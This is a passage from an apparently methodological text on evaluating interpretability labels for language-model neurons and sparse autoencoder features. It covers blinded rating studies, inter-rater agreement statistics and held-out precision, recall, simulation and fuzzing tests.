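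Suppose again that the months neuron fires weakly on 900 tokens that aren't months and more strongly on 100 that are. The 900 are all in the lowest interval, and the months are spread evenly over the other ten. A rater will find that "months" fits all of the top 20 examples, 91% of a sample with the same number from each interval, and only 10% of a random sample of everything the neuron fires on.

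Sampling by interval is therefore a compromise, because it includes weak activations but gives them much less weight than their frequency would. A reader who wants to know what the text is usually about when a unit fires needs the 10% figure instead. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a set of notes on the later paper by Templeton and colleagues, objects that the bridge is irrelevant most of the time that the Golden Gate Bridge feature is active, and that naming the feature after its strongest examples gives "a false sense of security".

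The rater was Adam Jermyn, one of the paper's authors, who did not know whether he was looking at a feature or a neuron. He had helped write the rubric, which asks the rater to form an interpretation and then award points.

| Question | Points |
|---|---|
| How confident is the rater in the interpretation? | 0 to 3 |
| How well do the strongly activating tokens fit it? | 0 to 5 |
| How well do the output tokens that the unit makes more likely fit it? | 0 to 3 |
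| If some of those output tokens don't fit, does the size of the effect separate them from the ones that do? | 0 or 1 |
| How specific is the interpretation? | 0 to 3 |

The maximum is 14, because a unit with full marks for its output tokens can't earn the extra point. The questions about output tokens make this a broader test than the SoLU one. A unit that fires on Arabic script but makes the model more likely to write English would lose points, even though "Arabic script" correctly describes when it fires. Including specificity also helps by penalising labels like "words" that fit everything.

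Jermyn scored 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons. The median neuron scored 0, meaning he couldn't form any hypothesis about it. The median interval for features scored 12. Bricken and colleagues say that, "very subjectively", anything above 8 was quite interpretable. The labels also fitted intervals with higher activations better.

The medians may exaggerate the contrast. A rater who has no hypothesis about a unit cannot award it points, so units tend to score either zero or quite well. If 35% of the neurons in a layer scored 12 and the rest scored 0, the median would be 0. This result is therefore compatible with the pass rate of about 35% that Elhage and colleagues found for ordinary neurons.

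Jermyn also scored an average of two and a half intervals per unit, and intervals from the same unit share a hypothesis, so the 412 intervals are not independent pieces of evidence. Even so, the gap between the medians is nearly the whole length of the scale, and it would take a very large bias to produce that gap if there were no real difference. When Bricken and colleagues had the language model Claude label the units instead, the features again scored much higher.

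Zhou, Luo and others have since looked more formally at how the selection of examples affects what a person sees. In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), they consider image features and the common practice of showing only images whose activation exceeds a threshold. Strong activations are rare, so many of the selected images may be only just above the threshold. A small change to the threshold can then replace many of them and suggest a different theme. Their alternative has no cutoff. If $p(x)$ is how common an image is and $s(x)$ is the feature's activation on it, they sample in proportion to

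$$p(x)\,e^{\beta s(x)}$$

where a larger $\beta$ favours strong activations more. They tested the idea on points in two dimensions with an artificial score. When they raised the target for the average score slightly, the selection changed by between 25% and 54% less than it did with a threshold. This doesn't show that people would write better labels from such a sample. But a blinded rater can only judge the examples on the screen, so the rule for selecting them deserves as much attention as the blinding.

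### Blinded comparisons between autoencoders

By 2024, researchers had several competing designs for sparse autoencoders, and some researchers used blinded raters to compare the features. In the usual training, the penalty that pushes most of a feature's activations to zero also makes the remaining ones too small. A newer design, the gated autoencoder, addresses this by determining whether a feature is active separately from how active it is, and applying the penalty only to the first step. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) found in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* that this gave more accurate reconstructions for the same number of active features. They then checked whether the features had become harder to interpret.

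Five people rated 150 features from autoencoders trained on the language model Pythia-2.8B, and seven people rated 192 features from autoencoders trained on the larger Gemma-7B. Half of the features came from gated autoencoders and half from ordinary ones. The raters saw the features in random order and did not know which type of autoencoder, layer or part of the layer each came from. They looked for an explanation of each feature, particularly of its strongest examples, wrote down any they found, and answered "Yes", "Maybe" or "No" to whether the feature was interpretable.

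The blinding had one fault. Because of a software problem, the raters judged the features from Gemma's attention layers separately, so they knew which part of the model these came from. This probably did little harm, because the raters still did not know which features were gated.

The design also controlled for differences between raters. Each rater judged pairs of features, one gated and one ordinary, from the same place in the same model, and the analysis compared the answers within each pair. A strict rater would mark down both features, leaving the difference between them roughly unchanged.

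Gated features scored 0.13 higher on average than ordinary ones, with "No" counted as 0, "Maybe" as 1 and "Yes" as 2. The 90% confidence interval was 0 to 0.26. If gated features were no better, a result at least this favourable would occur about 6% of the time. Rajamanoharan and colleagues conclude that gated features are at least comparable to ordinary ones, but don't claim they are better. That seems right, because the interval makes it unlikely that gated features are noticeably worse, which was the main worry about the new design.

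A further analysis found a larger difference in one part of the model. Among features trained on the output of the feed-forward layers, gated ones scored 0.40 higher (p = 0.003). The difference was 0.05 for attention layers and −0.07 for the residual stream. The feed-forward p-value stays below 0.01 when multiplied by three to correct for testing three parts of the model. But the researchers also looked for differences between layers and between raters, so the finding needs confirmation on a new sample.

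The paper's introduction calls this a double-blind study. In medicine, the term usually means that neither the patients nor the doctors know who received which treatment. Features, unlike patients, cannot be influenced by expectations, so only the raters need to be blinded, unless someone who knows the answers is with them while they work.

A few months later, the same group tested JumpReLU autoencoders, which set a feature's activation to zero unless it exceeds a threshold learned for that feature. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) compared them with gated autoencoders and with TopK autoencoders, which keep a fixed number of the strongest features for each input. They chose 81 autoencoders trained on Gemma 2 9B, covering the three designs, three layers, three parts of each layer and three levels of sparsity. Five raters each judged one feature from every autoencoder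 in random order, which gave 405 ratings.

This time the raters saw examples from the whole range of activations, as in *Towards Monosemanticity*, and judged whether the feature was mostly monosemantic. Their answers were similar for all three designs. But with 135 ratings per design, the study was probably too small to detect a difference of ten percentage points. It supports the claim that JumpReLU features are not much harder to interpret than the others, but it can't be used to rank the designs.

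In these studies, authors and outsiders were not clearly separate groups. The paper on gated autoencoders describes its raters as experts and thanks Nicolas Sonnerat for help with labelling features. He was not an author of that paper, but he is an author of the paper on JumpReLU.

### Clues to where a unit came from

Hiding a unit's name can still leave clues to its source. Bricken and colleagues found that, on randomly chosen text, features had an activation of zero on an average of 88% of tokens, compared with 54% for neurons. An author who works with autoencoders every day knows that features fire rarely, and could use this to guess which units are features.

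This clue could often reveal whether a unit is a feature or a neuron. Suppose every feature and every neuron fired at the average rate for its kind, independently on each token. A rater who saw a unit's activations on 20 random tokens, and guessed "feature" whenever the unit was inactive on at least 15 of them, would be right about 96% of the time. The true figure would be lower because real units vary a lot and neighbouring tokens resemble each other, but it could still be far above the 50% that blinding is supposed to ensure.

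Raters in the other studies may also have had clues to where a unit came from. The SoLU raters saw each firing highlighted in a shade of red that depended on the activation. Since SoLU shrinks weak activations, snippets from SoLU models might have had fewer pale highlights. Ordinary autoencoders tend to have many weak activations that gated ones would cut off, and a rater might notice these on a chart of a feature's activations.

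TopK and JumpReLU autoencoders have more features that fire on over 10% of tokens than gated ones do, but this hardly affects a random sample. Such features made up less than 0.06% of the features in any autoencoder in the study, so 135 random features would most likely include none. The ratings therefore provide almost no evidence about these features, which tend to be less interpretable, as Rajamanoharan and colleagues found.

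These points are inferences, since none of the four papers reports testing whether the raters could tell where the units came from. Such a test would take little extra work. Raters could guess the source of each unit after rating it, much as researchers in some medical trials ask patients at the end which treatment they think they received. If half of 100 units come from each source, a rater guessing at random has about a 3% chance of getting 60 or more right.

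A leak in the blinding matters more when the measured difference is small. Recognising features is unlikely to have raised their median score from 0 to 12. But the 0.13 advantage for gated features amounts to raising one answer by one step, say from "Maybe" to "Yes", in every eight pairs. Raters could have produced that whole advantage if they sometimes recognised the gated features and scored them slightly higher.

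Researchers can reduce the clues by showing the same number of active and inactive tokens for every unit and leaving out charts of how often each unit fires. They can also replace activations with ranks, so that every unit's strongest example has the same shade. However, these changes also hide information that could be useful to the rater. For example, a unit that fires on half of all tokens is unlikely to represent months.

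### Misleading themes and missing counterexamples

Even perfect blinding only prevents raters from favouring one source over another. If the top examples suggest a theme that doesn't describe the unit, a rater who knows nothing about the unit's source will still see the theme. The BERT annotators worked blind and still found patterns for most of the random directions.

Such mistakes distort comparisons less than they distort the individual figures. Suppose that a share $p$ of a model's units deserves to pass, and that raters also pass a share $\lambda$ of the rest because they see themes that aren't there. The measured share is then

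$$p + \lambda(1-p)$$

If $\lambda$ is 30% for both of two models, true shares of 35% and 60% would be measured as about 55% and 72%. The better model still scores higher, but the gap shrinks from 25 points to 17.5. In the SoLU study, the strictest rater did find the largest difference. So a blinded study can correctly find that one design is better than another while greatly overstating how many units in each are interpretable.

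To estimate how many passes are mistakes, researchers can add decoys to the shuffled pile, such as random directions or units from a network with random weights. If 30% of the decoys pass, readers know roughly how far to discount the other pass rates. Decoys are useful for machine raters too. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found that automatic scores often fail to separate trained networks from random ones.

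Raters also can't tell where a label fails if they see only examples on which the unit fires. Elhage and colleagues describe a neuron that appears to fire on numbers only when they count people, as in "twelve guests". A hurried rater might label it "numbers". That label fits all of the neuron's strongest firings, so the neuron would pass the 80% rule. But if one number in ten counts people, the label would be wrong about 90% of the numbers in the text.

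The SoLU models also contained three neurons for the word "die", one for German, one for Dutch and one for Afrikaans. The top examples for the German neuron would show "die" in German sentences, but not whether the neuron also fires on "die" in Dutch, so the rater would have to guess between "die" in German and "die" in several languages. The rater could tell which label is right if also shown Dutch sentences containing "die" on which the neuron does not fire.

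Elhage and colleagues did not measure how often their raters missed such failures. They could have shown new raters some neurons that had passed, together with negative examples, and counted how many still passed.

Collecting negative examples takes an extra step, because researchers need a label before they can look for text that fits it. Once a rater has labelled a neuron "numbers", someone has to gather new snippets that contain numbers, whether or not the neuron fires on them, and hide the activations. A second rater who has only the label can then mark the words on which the neuron should fire, and the researchers can compare those marks with the activations.

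## Measuring agreement between raters

Even a well-blinded rater's verdict depends partly on the unit and partly on the rater's own habits. If one person passes 35% of a layer's neurons, a stricter person might pass 20%, and researchers could not detect this difference from the first person's answers alone. To separate the two influences, they need at least two people to judge the same units.

In the SoLU study, all three raters passed about 60% of the SoLU neurons, but two of them passed about 40% of the ordinary neurons and the third passed only about 20%. The benefit of SoLU was therefore about 20 percentage points according to two raters and about 40 according to the third, so the paper could have reported either figure if it had used a single rater.

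After unblinding the data and discussing it, Elhage and colleagues came to think that the third rater had a higher standard and was less willing to ignore small activations. A higher standard can't be the whole explanation, because it should have lowered the pass rate for SoLU neurons too. The rater's objection to small activations explains more, because SoLU shrinks them and so would leave the rater less to object to. Elhage and colleagues say SoLU's benefit might be larger under a stricter definition of "interpretable", but they hesitate to conclude much from this.

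Similar pass rates don't prove that raters agree. Two raters who each pass 40 of 100 neurons might pass the same 40 or have none in common, so researchers have to compare their answers neuron by neuron.

### Correcting for chance

Suppose two raters each judge the same 100 features.

| | Second rater says yes | Second rater says no |
|---|---|---|
| First rater says yes | 84 | 6 |
| First rater says no | 6 | 4 |

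The two raters agree on 88 of the 100 features, but they would be expected to agree on about 82 by chance. Each rater said yes to 90 features. If they had picked those 90 at random, they would both have said yes to about 81 features and both said no to about 1.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = \sum_k p_{1k}\,p_{2k}$$

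where $p_{1k}$ and $p_{2k}$ are the shares of units to which the first and second rater gave answer $k$. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Here it is (0.88 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.33.

Chance agreement is lower when the answers are more evenly split. For *ChildGaze* (2026), a dataset about children's behaviour, two annotators judged whether each child was collaborating, and each said yes about half the time. They agreed on 93% of 1,418 cases, for a kappa of 0.86. If the feature raters had also said yes half the time, their 88% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.76.

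The low kappa reflects a real weakness in the feature ratings. At least one rater rejected 16 of the features, but both rejected only 4, so the ratings give little help in deciding which features to discard. Kappa can also be low because a sample has few bad features, which is a good reason to publish all four counts, but raw agreement alone would hide how much the raters disagreed about which features to reject.

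Kappa also falls when raters differ in strictness. Suppose one rater passes 20% of neurons, another passes 40%, and the second passes every neuron that the first does. They never disagree about which of two neurons is better, but their kappa is only 0.55, the maximum for those pass rates.

### Ratings on a scale and larger groups of raters

Ordinary kappa treats every disagreement as equally serious. On a scale from 1 to 5, this means that a 4 and a 5 count as just as far apart as a 1 and a 5. Weighted kappa gives each disagreement a penalty $w_{ij}$:

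$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{ij} w_{ij}\,o_{ij}}{\sum_{ij} w_{ij}\,e_{ij}}$$

Here $o_{ij}$ is the share of units that the first rater scored $i$ and the second scored $j$, and $e_{ij}$ is the share expected by chance. The usual version uses quadratic weights, $w_{ij} = (i-j)^2$, so a disagreement between 4 and 5 has a weight of 1 and a disagreement between 1 and 5 has a weight of 16.

Krippendorff's alpha has a similar form, $\alpha = 1 - D_o/D_e$, where $D_o$ is the average disagreement between ratings of the same unit and $D_e$ is the average disagreement between ratings drawn from the whole pool.

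| Coefficient | When to use it |
|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | Two raters judge all the same units and choose between unordered answers, such as yes and no. |
| Weighted kappa | Two raters judge all the same units on an ordered scale. |
| Fleiss' kappa | Three or more raters choose between unordered answers. |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Any number of raters use any type of answer, and some ratings may be missing. |

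For the 100 features above, kappa and alpha are almost identical. They differ more when one rater is stricter than another, because alpha pools all the raters' ratings and so counts the difference in strictness fully as disagreement.

### Two authors and 40 features

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, built an automated agent that describes a feature in three parts: the text that activates it, the words the model favours when the feature is strengthened, and the connection between the two. For example, a feature might fire on "kitten" and promote words like "cute". Two of the authors rated the agent's descriptions of 40 features without seeing each other's answers or the automatic scores.

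The two raters agreed well on how plausible the stated connection was. Their ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, had a weighted kappa of 0.841, and 92.5% were within one point of each other. When Liu and colleagues counted ratings of 4 or 5 as passes, the raters agreed on 37 of the 40 features, for an ordinary kappa of 0.826.

The raters agreed less about the kind of connection between the concept that activates a feature and the concept it promotes. They chose between "Equivalent" (the concepts are the same), "Shift" (the concepts differ but have a clear link) and "Break" (there is no coherent link). They gave the same answer for 70% of features, and kappa was 0.576. The pass–fail figure of 0.826 is a better comparison than the weighted figure of 0.841, which gives partial credit for near misses.

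In one of the paper's main findings, a language model assigned the same three labels to a larger set of features and put 70.7% of them under "Shift" or "Break". That percentage is uncertain if trained people often disagree about the labels. It would be more reliable if most of the disagreements were between "Shift" and "Break", since both count towards the total, but an overall kappa doesn't show which labels the raters disagreed on.

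Forty features is also a small sample. Liu and colleagues report no confidence intervals, but a standard approximation gives 95% intervals of about 0.64 to 1 for the pass–fail kappa and 0.38 to 0.78 for the relation labels.

The 40 features were chosen to include low, middle and high automatic scores, so the sample probably contained more failures than a random one would. This lowers chance agreement and raises kappa. If 90% of the features had passed, the same 92.5% agreement would have given a kappa of only 0.58.

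Leaving out borderline cases makes agreement easier still. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) reports an average kappa of 0.83 between a language model and a rule that classifies features by three thresholds. In each layer tested, half of the sample passed all three thresholds and the other half failed all three, so the language model never judged a feature that passed only one or two.

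### Nine evaluators with almost no agreement

Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability*, report much lower coefficients, but their evaluators rated explanations rather than unit labels. A language model wrote the explanations in answer to questions about a network's components. Nine evaluators per network scored them from 1 to 5 for seven qualities, such as correctness, usefulness and coherence.

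The average alpha was 0.021 for a network that generates faces and −0.009 for an image classifier, so agreement was about what would be expected by chance. Yet 78.4% of paired ratings for the first network and 75.9% for the second were within one point of each other.

Chouman and colleagues attribute the contrast to experts scoring more strictly than beginners, which reduces alpha even if everyone ranks the explanations in the same order. They regard the share of ratings within one point as evidence of strong practical agreement.

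A high share of scores within one point of each other is weak evidence that evaluators agree about the explanations, because evaluators who ignore them can produce nearly the same share. If evaluators scored at random, giving a score of 5 in 35% of cases, 4 in 40%, 3 in 20% and 2 in 5%, their average score would be 4.05. Two of them would give the same score 32.5% of the time and be within one point 78.5% of the time. For the first network, the actual average was 4.01, with identical scores in 32.1% of pairs and scores within one point in 78.4%.

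The differences in strictness also seem too small to explain the result. For the first network, beginners averaged 4.17, intermediates 4.11 and experts 3.76. If the groups were equal in size and the scores were spread as in the imaginary example, these differences would account for about 4% of the variation in scores, so removing them would barely change alpha.

Chouman and colleagues also say that the evaluators agreed on which qualities were strongest. They cite Kendall's W, which is 1 when all raters produce the same ranking. It was 0.260 for the first network and 0.083 for the second. But nine people ranking the qualities at random would average about 0.11, so there was weak agreement for the first network and none for the second. The test also compares rankings of the seven qualities, so it can't show whether the evaluators agreed about which explanations were better.

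None of this proves that the evaluators were careless. Alpha can be low even with careful evaluators if all the explanations are about equally good, just as it can when nearly every feature passes. To test whether differences in strictness lowered alpha, researchers could subtract each evaluator's average score from their ratings and recalculate it, or calculate it among the experts alone.

### Agreement on free-text labels

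To calculate an agreement coefficient, researchers need answers that either match or don't, but raters usually label units with phrases. For a neuron that responds to months, one rater might write "months of the year", another "dates" and a third "calendar terms". Whether they agree depends on how close two phrases must be to count as a match, and researchers who set this rule after reading the phrases can choose almost any level of agreement.

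In *Network Dissection*, Bau and colleagues showed online raters 15 images with a unit's most active regions highlighted, then asked them to accept or reject a human-written label for the unit. A second group of raters judged the labels that the first group had accepted, and agreed with 82%, 76%, 83%, 82% and 91% of them in the first through fifth convolutional layers, respectively. Bau and colleagues suggest that people agree more easily about the objects and parts in the top layer than about the shapes and textures in lower layers.

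These percentages are not comparable to kappa, because they leave out the labels the first group rejected. A second group that accepted almost everything would score close to 100%. In the example with 100 features, the second rater accepted 84 of the 90 features the first rater accepted (93%), but kappa was only 0.33.

The percentages are still useful for correcting other figures. If both groups have to accept a label, the interpretable share of units across the five layers falls from 64% to about 53%. The percentages also give a realistic target for automatic labels. In the top layer, raters accepted 71% of the labels that *Network Dissection* produced, compared with 91% of the labels written by people. The gap was wider in the bottom layer (37% compared with 82%), partly because the list of concepts had too few of the colours and textures that those units detect.

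This method probably overstates agreement because raters only have to accept a phrase. In a stricter method, two people write labels independently, and a third, who doesn't know which unit each label came from, judges whether the labels mean the same thing. Researchers can estimate chance agreement by mixing in pairs of labels from different units. If the third person judges that the labels match in 60% of the same-unit pairs and 10% of the different-unit pairs, the agreement corrected for chance is (0.6 − 0.1)/(1 − 0.1), or about 0.56.

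Researchers can also ignore the wording and compare what the labels predict. Each rater uses their own label to mark the inputs on which the unit should fire, and the researchers compare the marks. "Months" and "names of months" would then agree almost completely, while "months" and "dates" would not.

### Agreement between people and language models

*C²R* used predictions like these to check whether GPT-5-mini, a small language model from OpenAI, could replace human judges. For each of 30 features, three people recruited at a university studied examples that activated the feature, wrote a description, and predicted which of 15 new examples would activate it. Each person made 450 predictions, and on average 97.3% of them matched the model's. But the correlation between the scores that people and the model gave to features was only 0.74, ranging from 0.63 to 0.86 depending on the person.

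The match rate and the correlation differ because the match rate compares individual yes-or-no predictions, while the correlation compares the share of correct predictions for each feature. The correlation therefore depends on how much these shares vary between features.

A match rate of 97.3% means about 12 mismatches in 450 predictions, each of which changes a feature's score by 1/15. If the mismatches are scattered at random, a correlation of 0.74 implies that the scores have a standard deviation of about 0.06, slightly less than the change from one mismatch. So most features scored about the same, and a single mismatch could move a feature far up or down the ranking. If the scores were three times as spread out, the same 12 mismatches would give a correlation of about 0.97.

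The match rate therefore supports using GPT-5-mini for individual predictions or for averages over many features. The model is less reliable for deciding which of two features is more interpretable. The match rate could also be inflated if few examples activate the feature, because all the raters would then answer no most of the time.

Comparing one language model's scores with another's is a weaker check, since the models may share biases. When GPT-5, a larger OpenAI model, rescored the features, the correlation between its scores and GPT-5-mini's ranged from 0.81 to 0.94, depending on the type of autoencoder. These correlations were mostly higher than those with people's scores.

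Liu and colleagues found the reverse. Their main judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, agreed with the two human raters on 95.0% and 92.5% of pass decisions about how a feature's inputs and outputs connect. It agreed with GPT-5.6-Sol, a language model from a different company, on only 80.4%. This difference may be due to the samples, since the people judged 40 features chosen to include clear successes and failures, while the second model judged descriptions from the full set of 250, most of which had passed. Agreement with people might therefore have been lower on a typical set of features.

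### Agreeing on the wrong label

Raters can agree on a label that is wrong. The SoLU raters saw almost no negative examples, so all three could have passed a neuron because of the same overly broad label. Similarly, annotators in the BERT study usually agreed that a random direction had a pattern.

The figures for *C²R* suggest that such shared mistakes are common. On average, GPT-5-mini's predictions for these kinds of autoencoders were right about 92% of the time. If that was also true of the 30 features in the human study, the model was wrong about 8% of the time but disagreed with people only 2.7% of the time. People must then have made the same mistake about two-thirds of the time the model was wrong. This makes sense because both learned about the feature from the same kind of evidence.

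Researchers can make agreement more informative by showing each rater different examples, ideally from different sources. Two raters of BERT's neuron 221 would probably disagree if one saw Quora questions and the other saw Wikipedia sentences.

Low agreement is easier to interpret than high agreement. If two raters judge whether each of 100 features meets the same standard and disagree on 12, one of them must be wrong each time, so their average error rate is at least 6%.

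### What a paper should report

Readers need to know how many raters there were, whether they were authors, and how many units more than one of them judged. Overlap reduces the number of features that raters can cover. Two people who can each make 100 judgements could cover 200 features with no overlap, 160 with 40 in common, or 100 with complete overlap. But 40 shared features give only a rough estimate of agreement, as the intervals for Liu and colleagues' study show.

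The paper should name the coefficient and any weights, and give an interval and the full table of answers. It should say whether the units were a random sample. The coefficient should come from the answers the raters gave before any discussion.

How researchers resolve disagreements between raters can also change the main result. In the example with 100 features, 84% count as interpretable if both raters must say yes, and 96% if one is enough. Liu and colleagues avoided choosing a rule by comparing the automatic scores with each rater separately. Researchers who need a single figure should fix the rule before the rating starts.

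A complete report on the 100 features could be as short as this: "Two authors independently judged the same 100 randomly chosen features without knowing their source. Both said yes to 84 and no to 4, and each said yes to 6 that the other rejected. Cohen's kappa was 0.33 (95% interval 0.04 to 0.62). A third rater, who had not seen their answers, decided the 12 disputed cases."

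## Testing labels on inputs they were not made from

Raters who study the same examples can agree on a label and all be wrong about the unit. A held-out prediction test instead checks the label against the unit's activations. The researcher writes a label from one set of inputs. A predictor, usually a language model, is given only the label and estimates how the unit will respond to a different set. The researcher then runs the network on those inputs and compares the estimates with the real activations.

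How easily a label can fail depends on the new inputs it is tested on. The label "months of the year" will do well on a mixture of obvious months and unrelated text, and worse if the mixture includes "Tuesday", "Sept." and "you may leave".

### Precision and recall

Suppose the researcher runs the hypothetical months neuron on a million tokens of new text, with these results.

| | Neuron fires | Neuron does not fire | Total |
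|---|---|---|---|
| Label fits | 800 | 1,200 | 2,000 |
| Label does not fit | 200 | 997,800 | 998,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

The test treats the label as the prediction, so a token counts as predicted if the label fits it. Recall is the share of the neuron's firings that were on predicted tokens, 800 out of 1,000, or 0.8. Precision is the share of predicted tokens on which the neuron fired, 800 out of 2,000, or 0.4. The neuron's top 20 examples all fit the label, but the neuron did not fire on three-fifths of the months in the text.

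Someone who treated the neuron as a detector of months would swap the terms "precision" and "recall", so readers should check which convention a paper uses. In the convention used here, low recall counts against the claim that the neuron responds only to months, and low precision counts against the claim that it responds to all months.

Top-activating examples can't show that a label has low precision, because the neuron fires on all of them. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) say in *Beyond Top Activations* that most evaluations still check labels only against such examples, and so measure only recall.

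Plain accuracy is no use for a unit that fires this rarely. The label is right about 99.86% of the tokens, but a label that predicted no firings at all would be right about 99.9%. Researchers therefore often use the F1 score, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$, or the correlation between predictions and activations. If both are simply yes or no and the unit fires rarely, the correlation is close to the square root of $PR$:

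$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} \approx 0.53, \qquad \text{correlation} \approx \sqrt{PR} \approx 0.57$$

Both figures would be the same if precision were 0.8 and recall 0.4, so a reader cannot tell from either one whether the label is too broad or too narrow.

### Simulating activations

*Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), written for a university course, describes how OpenAI used simulation to score its labels for GPT-2's neurons. GPT-4 wrote each label from the 20 inputs, out of 50,000, that activated the neuron most. GPT-4 then used only the label to estimate the neuron's activation on every token of some evaluation text. The score is the correlation between the estimated and actual activations.

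Neurons often fire too rarely in random text to give a reliable score, so OpenAI also scored labels on a mixture of five top-activating and five random snippets per neuron. Its best labels scored 0.8 or more on this mixture.

A label that is much too broad can do well on such a mixture. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* gives the example of a neuron that fires only on "2000" but has the label "year 2000 and 2001". The label's precision is 0.5 if the two years are equally common. If a share $q$ of snippets contain "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random snippets does is

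$$1-(1-q)^5 \approx 5q$$

which is tiny for any one year. Without such a snippet, the label can score a perfect 1. The months label would fare nearly as well. If snippets are 50 tokens long and the 1,200 ignored months are scattered at random, there is about a 74% chance that the five random snippets contain none of them.

EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open-source tools for labelling features, illustrated the same weakness in 2024 with a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" has high recall and low precision, while "'stop' after 'don't'" has high precision and low recall. Simulation tends to favour the broad label. OpenAI's team had noticed the problem too, and its paper credits Leo Gao with discovering a "don't stop" neuron and first noticing that the labels were overly broad.

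Bricken and colleagues changed the sampling when they used Claude to label and simulate units. They tested each unit on 60 examples of nine tokens, or 540 predictions. Half of the examples came from across the unit's range of activations and half were random, and they reweighted the results to correct for oversampling text that activates the unit. This sampling catches labels that fit only the strongest activations. But the 30 random examples contain only 270 tokens, so they too will usually miss an uncommon word that fits the label but doesn't activate the unit.

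### Detection and fuzzing

Simulation takes a lot of compute because the language model has to estimate an activation for every token. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) instead treat a label as a yes-or-no classifier. Features are inactive on nearly all text, so a label's accuracy depends mostly on predicting whether the feature fires at all.

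In detection, a language model reads the label and a passage and decides whether the feature is active anywhere in the passage. In fuzzing, some tokens in the passage are marked, and the model decides whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the feature. Scoring 100,000 features with Llama 70B, an open model from Meta, would cost about $590 by detection, $680 by fuzzing and $3,600 by the cheapest form of simulation.

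The two tests miss different errors. If a feature fires on the year in dates such as "October 2019", the label "months" could pass detection, because the passages where the feature fires contain months, but it should fail fuzzing. For a feature Bricken and colleagues found that fires on "the" in mathematical writing, the label "the word 'the'" would do well at fuzzing but badly at detection, since almost every passage contains the word. Paulo and colleagues therefore recommend using more than one score.

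One study tested each label on 100 passages that activate the feature and 100 that do not. The activating passages included ten from each tenth of the feature's activation distribution. Labels written only from top examples were specific but missed many weaker activations, which a test on top examples alone would not have shown. Labels written from the whole distribution covered more of the weaker activations, though some were too vague to be informative.

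Using equal numbers of active and inactive passages makes precision look much better than it is. Suppose the million tokens from the months example are cut into 31,250 passages of 32 tokens, and no passage contains more than one month or firing. The neuron is active in 1,000 passages. A month appears in 1,200 of the other 30,250, or about 4%. In a test with 100 passages of each kind, the label will fit about 80 active passages and 4 inactive ones. It is right on 88% of these passages, and its precision seems to be 80 out of 84, or 95%, but its precision in the full text is 40%.

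Researchers can correct for this if they know how often the unit fires. If $b$ is the share of passages in which it fires, $R$ is the label's recall and $f$ is the share of inactive passages that the label fits, then

$$P = \frac{Rb}{Rb + f(1-b)}$$

However, $f$ is hard to measure for rare features, and Paulo and colleagues estimate that a typical feature activates in less than 0.01% of passages. If a feature activates in 0.01% of passages and its label has a recall of 0.8 but also fits 0.1% of the inactive passages, the label's precision is only 7%. A random sample of 100 inactive passages would have about a 90% chance of containing none that the label fits, so the test would miss the problem.

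EleutherAI acknowledged that random counterexamples are weak evidence about precision, and tried replacing them with passages that activate similar features. For a feature that responds to months, these passages might contain days of the week. This makes the test harder, but the result is no longer an estimate of precision in ordinary text. The group considered its version unfinished because it did not properly account for features that fire together.

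The language model doing the scoring can also be a source of error. In EleutherAI's fuzzing test, 50 of the 70 passages for each feature had correct marks, and the model recognised almost none of the 20 with incorrect marks. A model that always answered "correct" would be right 71% of the time. EleutherAI reported balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on the two kinds of passage, which would be only 50% for such a model.

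### Predicting output tokens

A label written from a unit's inputs can also predict the unit's effect on the output. In a one-layer language model, such as the one Bricken and colleagues studied, researchers can read from the weights which tokens a feature makes more likely to come next. The autoencoder's training did not use this information, so checking a label against it is a fairly independent test.

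Claude received the label and a series of output tokens, and judged whether the unit would promote each one. Half of the tokens were those the unit promotes most, and the rest were random. Claude was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. If it worked out some answers and guessed the rest, it worked out 48% of them for features and 16% for neurons.

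This is good evidence that many features have related inputs and outputs. But the choice of tokens again makes it easy for broad labels to do well. "Non-Latin scripts" would score almost as well as "Arabic script", because few of the random tokens would be in Hebrew or Korean. The test also leaves out tokens that the unit promotes only slightly or makes less likely.

### Error rates of GPT-4's labels

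*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* measures precision and recall separately for OpenAI's highest-scoring labels. For the paper, Huang, Geiger and colleagues drew 300 neurons at random from about 1,700 whose labels had scored at least 0.8.

To measure precision, they had GPT-3.5, an earlier OpenAI model, list 20 words or phrases that fit each label and put each one in a sentence, then checked whether the neuron fired on that word or phrase. To measure recall, they searched a large collection of text for passages that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the activating words fitted the label. They checked the material by hand, found more than 95% of it valid, and removed mistakes and ambiguous cases.

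Average precision was 0.64, meaning that more than a third of the words that fitted a label did not activate its neuron. Average recall was 0.50, meaning that the labels missed half of the firings. For example, a neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" in one sentence and not on "Thursday" in another. It also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

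GPT-4's labels were still much better than labels assigned to neurons at random, with an average F1 score of 0.56 compared with 0.00. But within the sample, F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with OpenAI's simulation score, so a label with a simulation score of 0.95 was no more accurate than one with 0.8. Since all 300 labels had high simulation scores, this result doesn't show whether a label that scores 0.8 is better than one that scores 0.2.

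Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero as a firing. This is stricter than OpenAI's claim, which was about the neurons' top-activating behaviour. Ignoring very weak activations might have raised recall, but it could also have lowered precision. The precision figure gives each listed word equal weight. A neuron that fires on the names of common colours but not on "magenta" would score higher on ordinary text, where "magenta" is rare.

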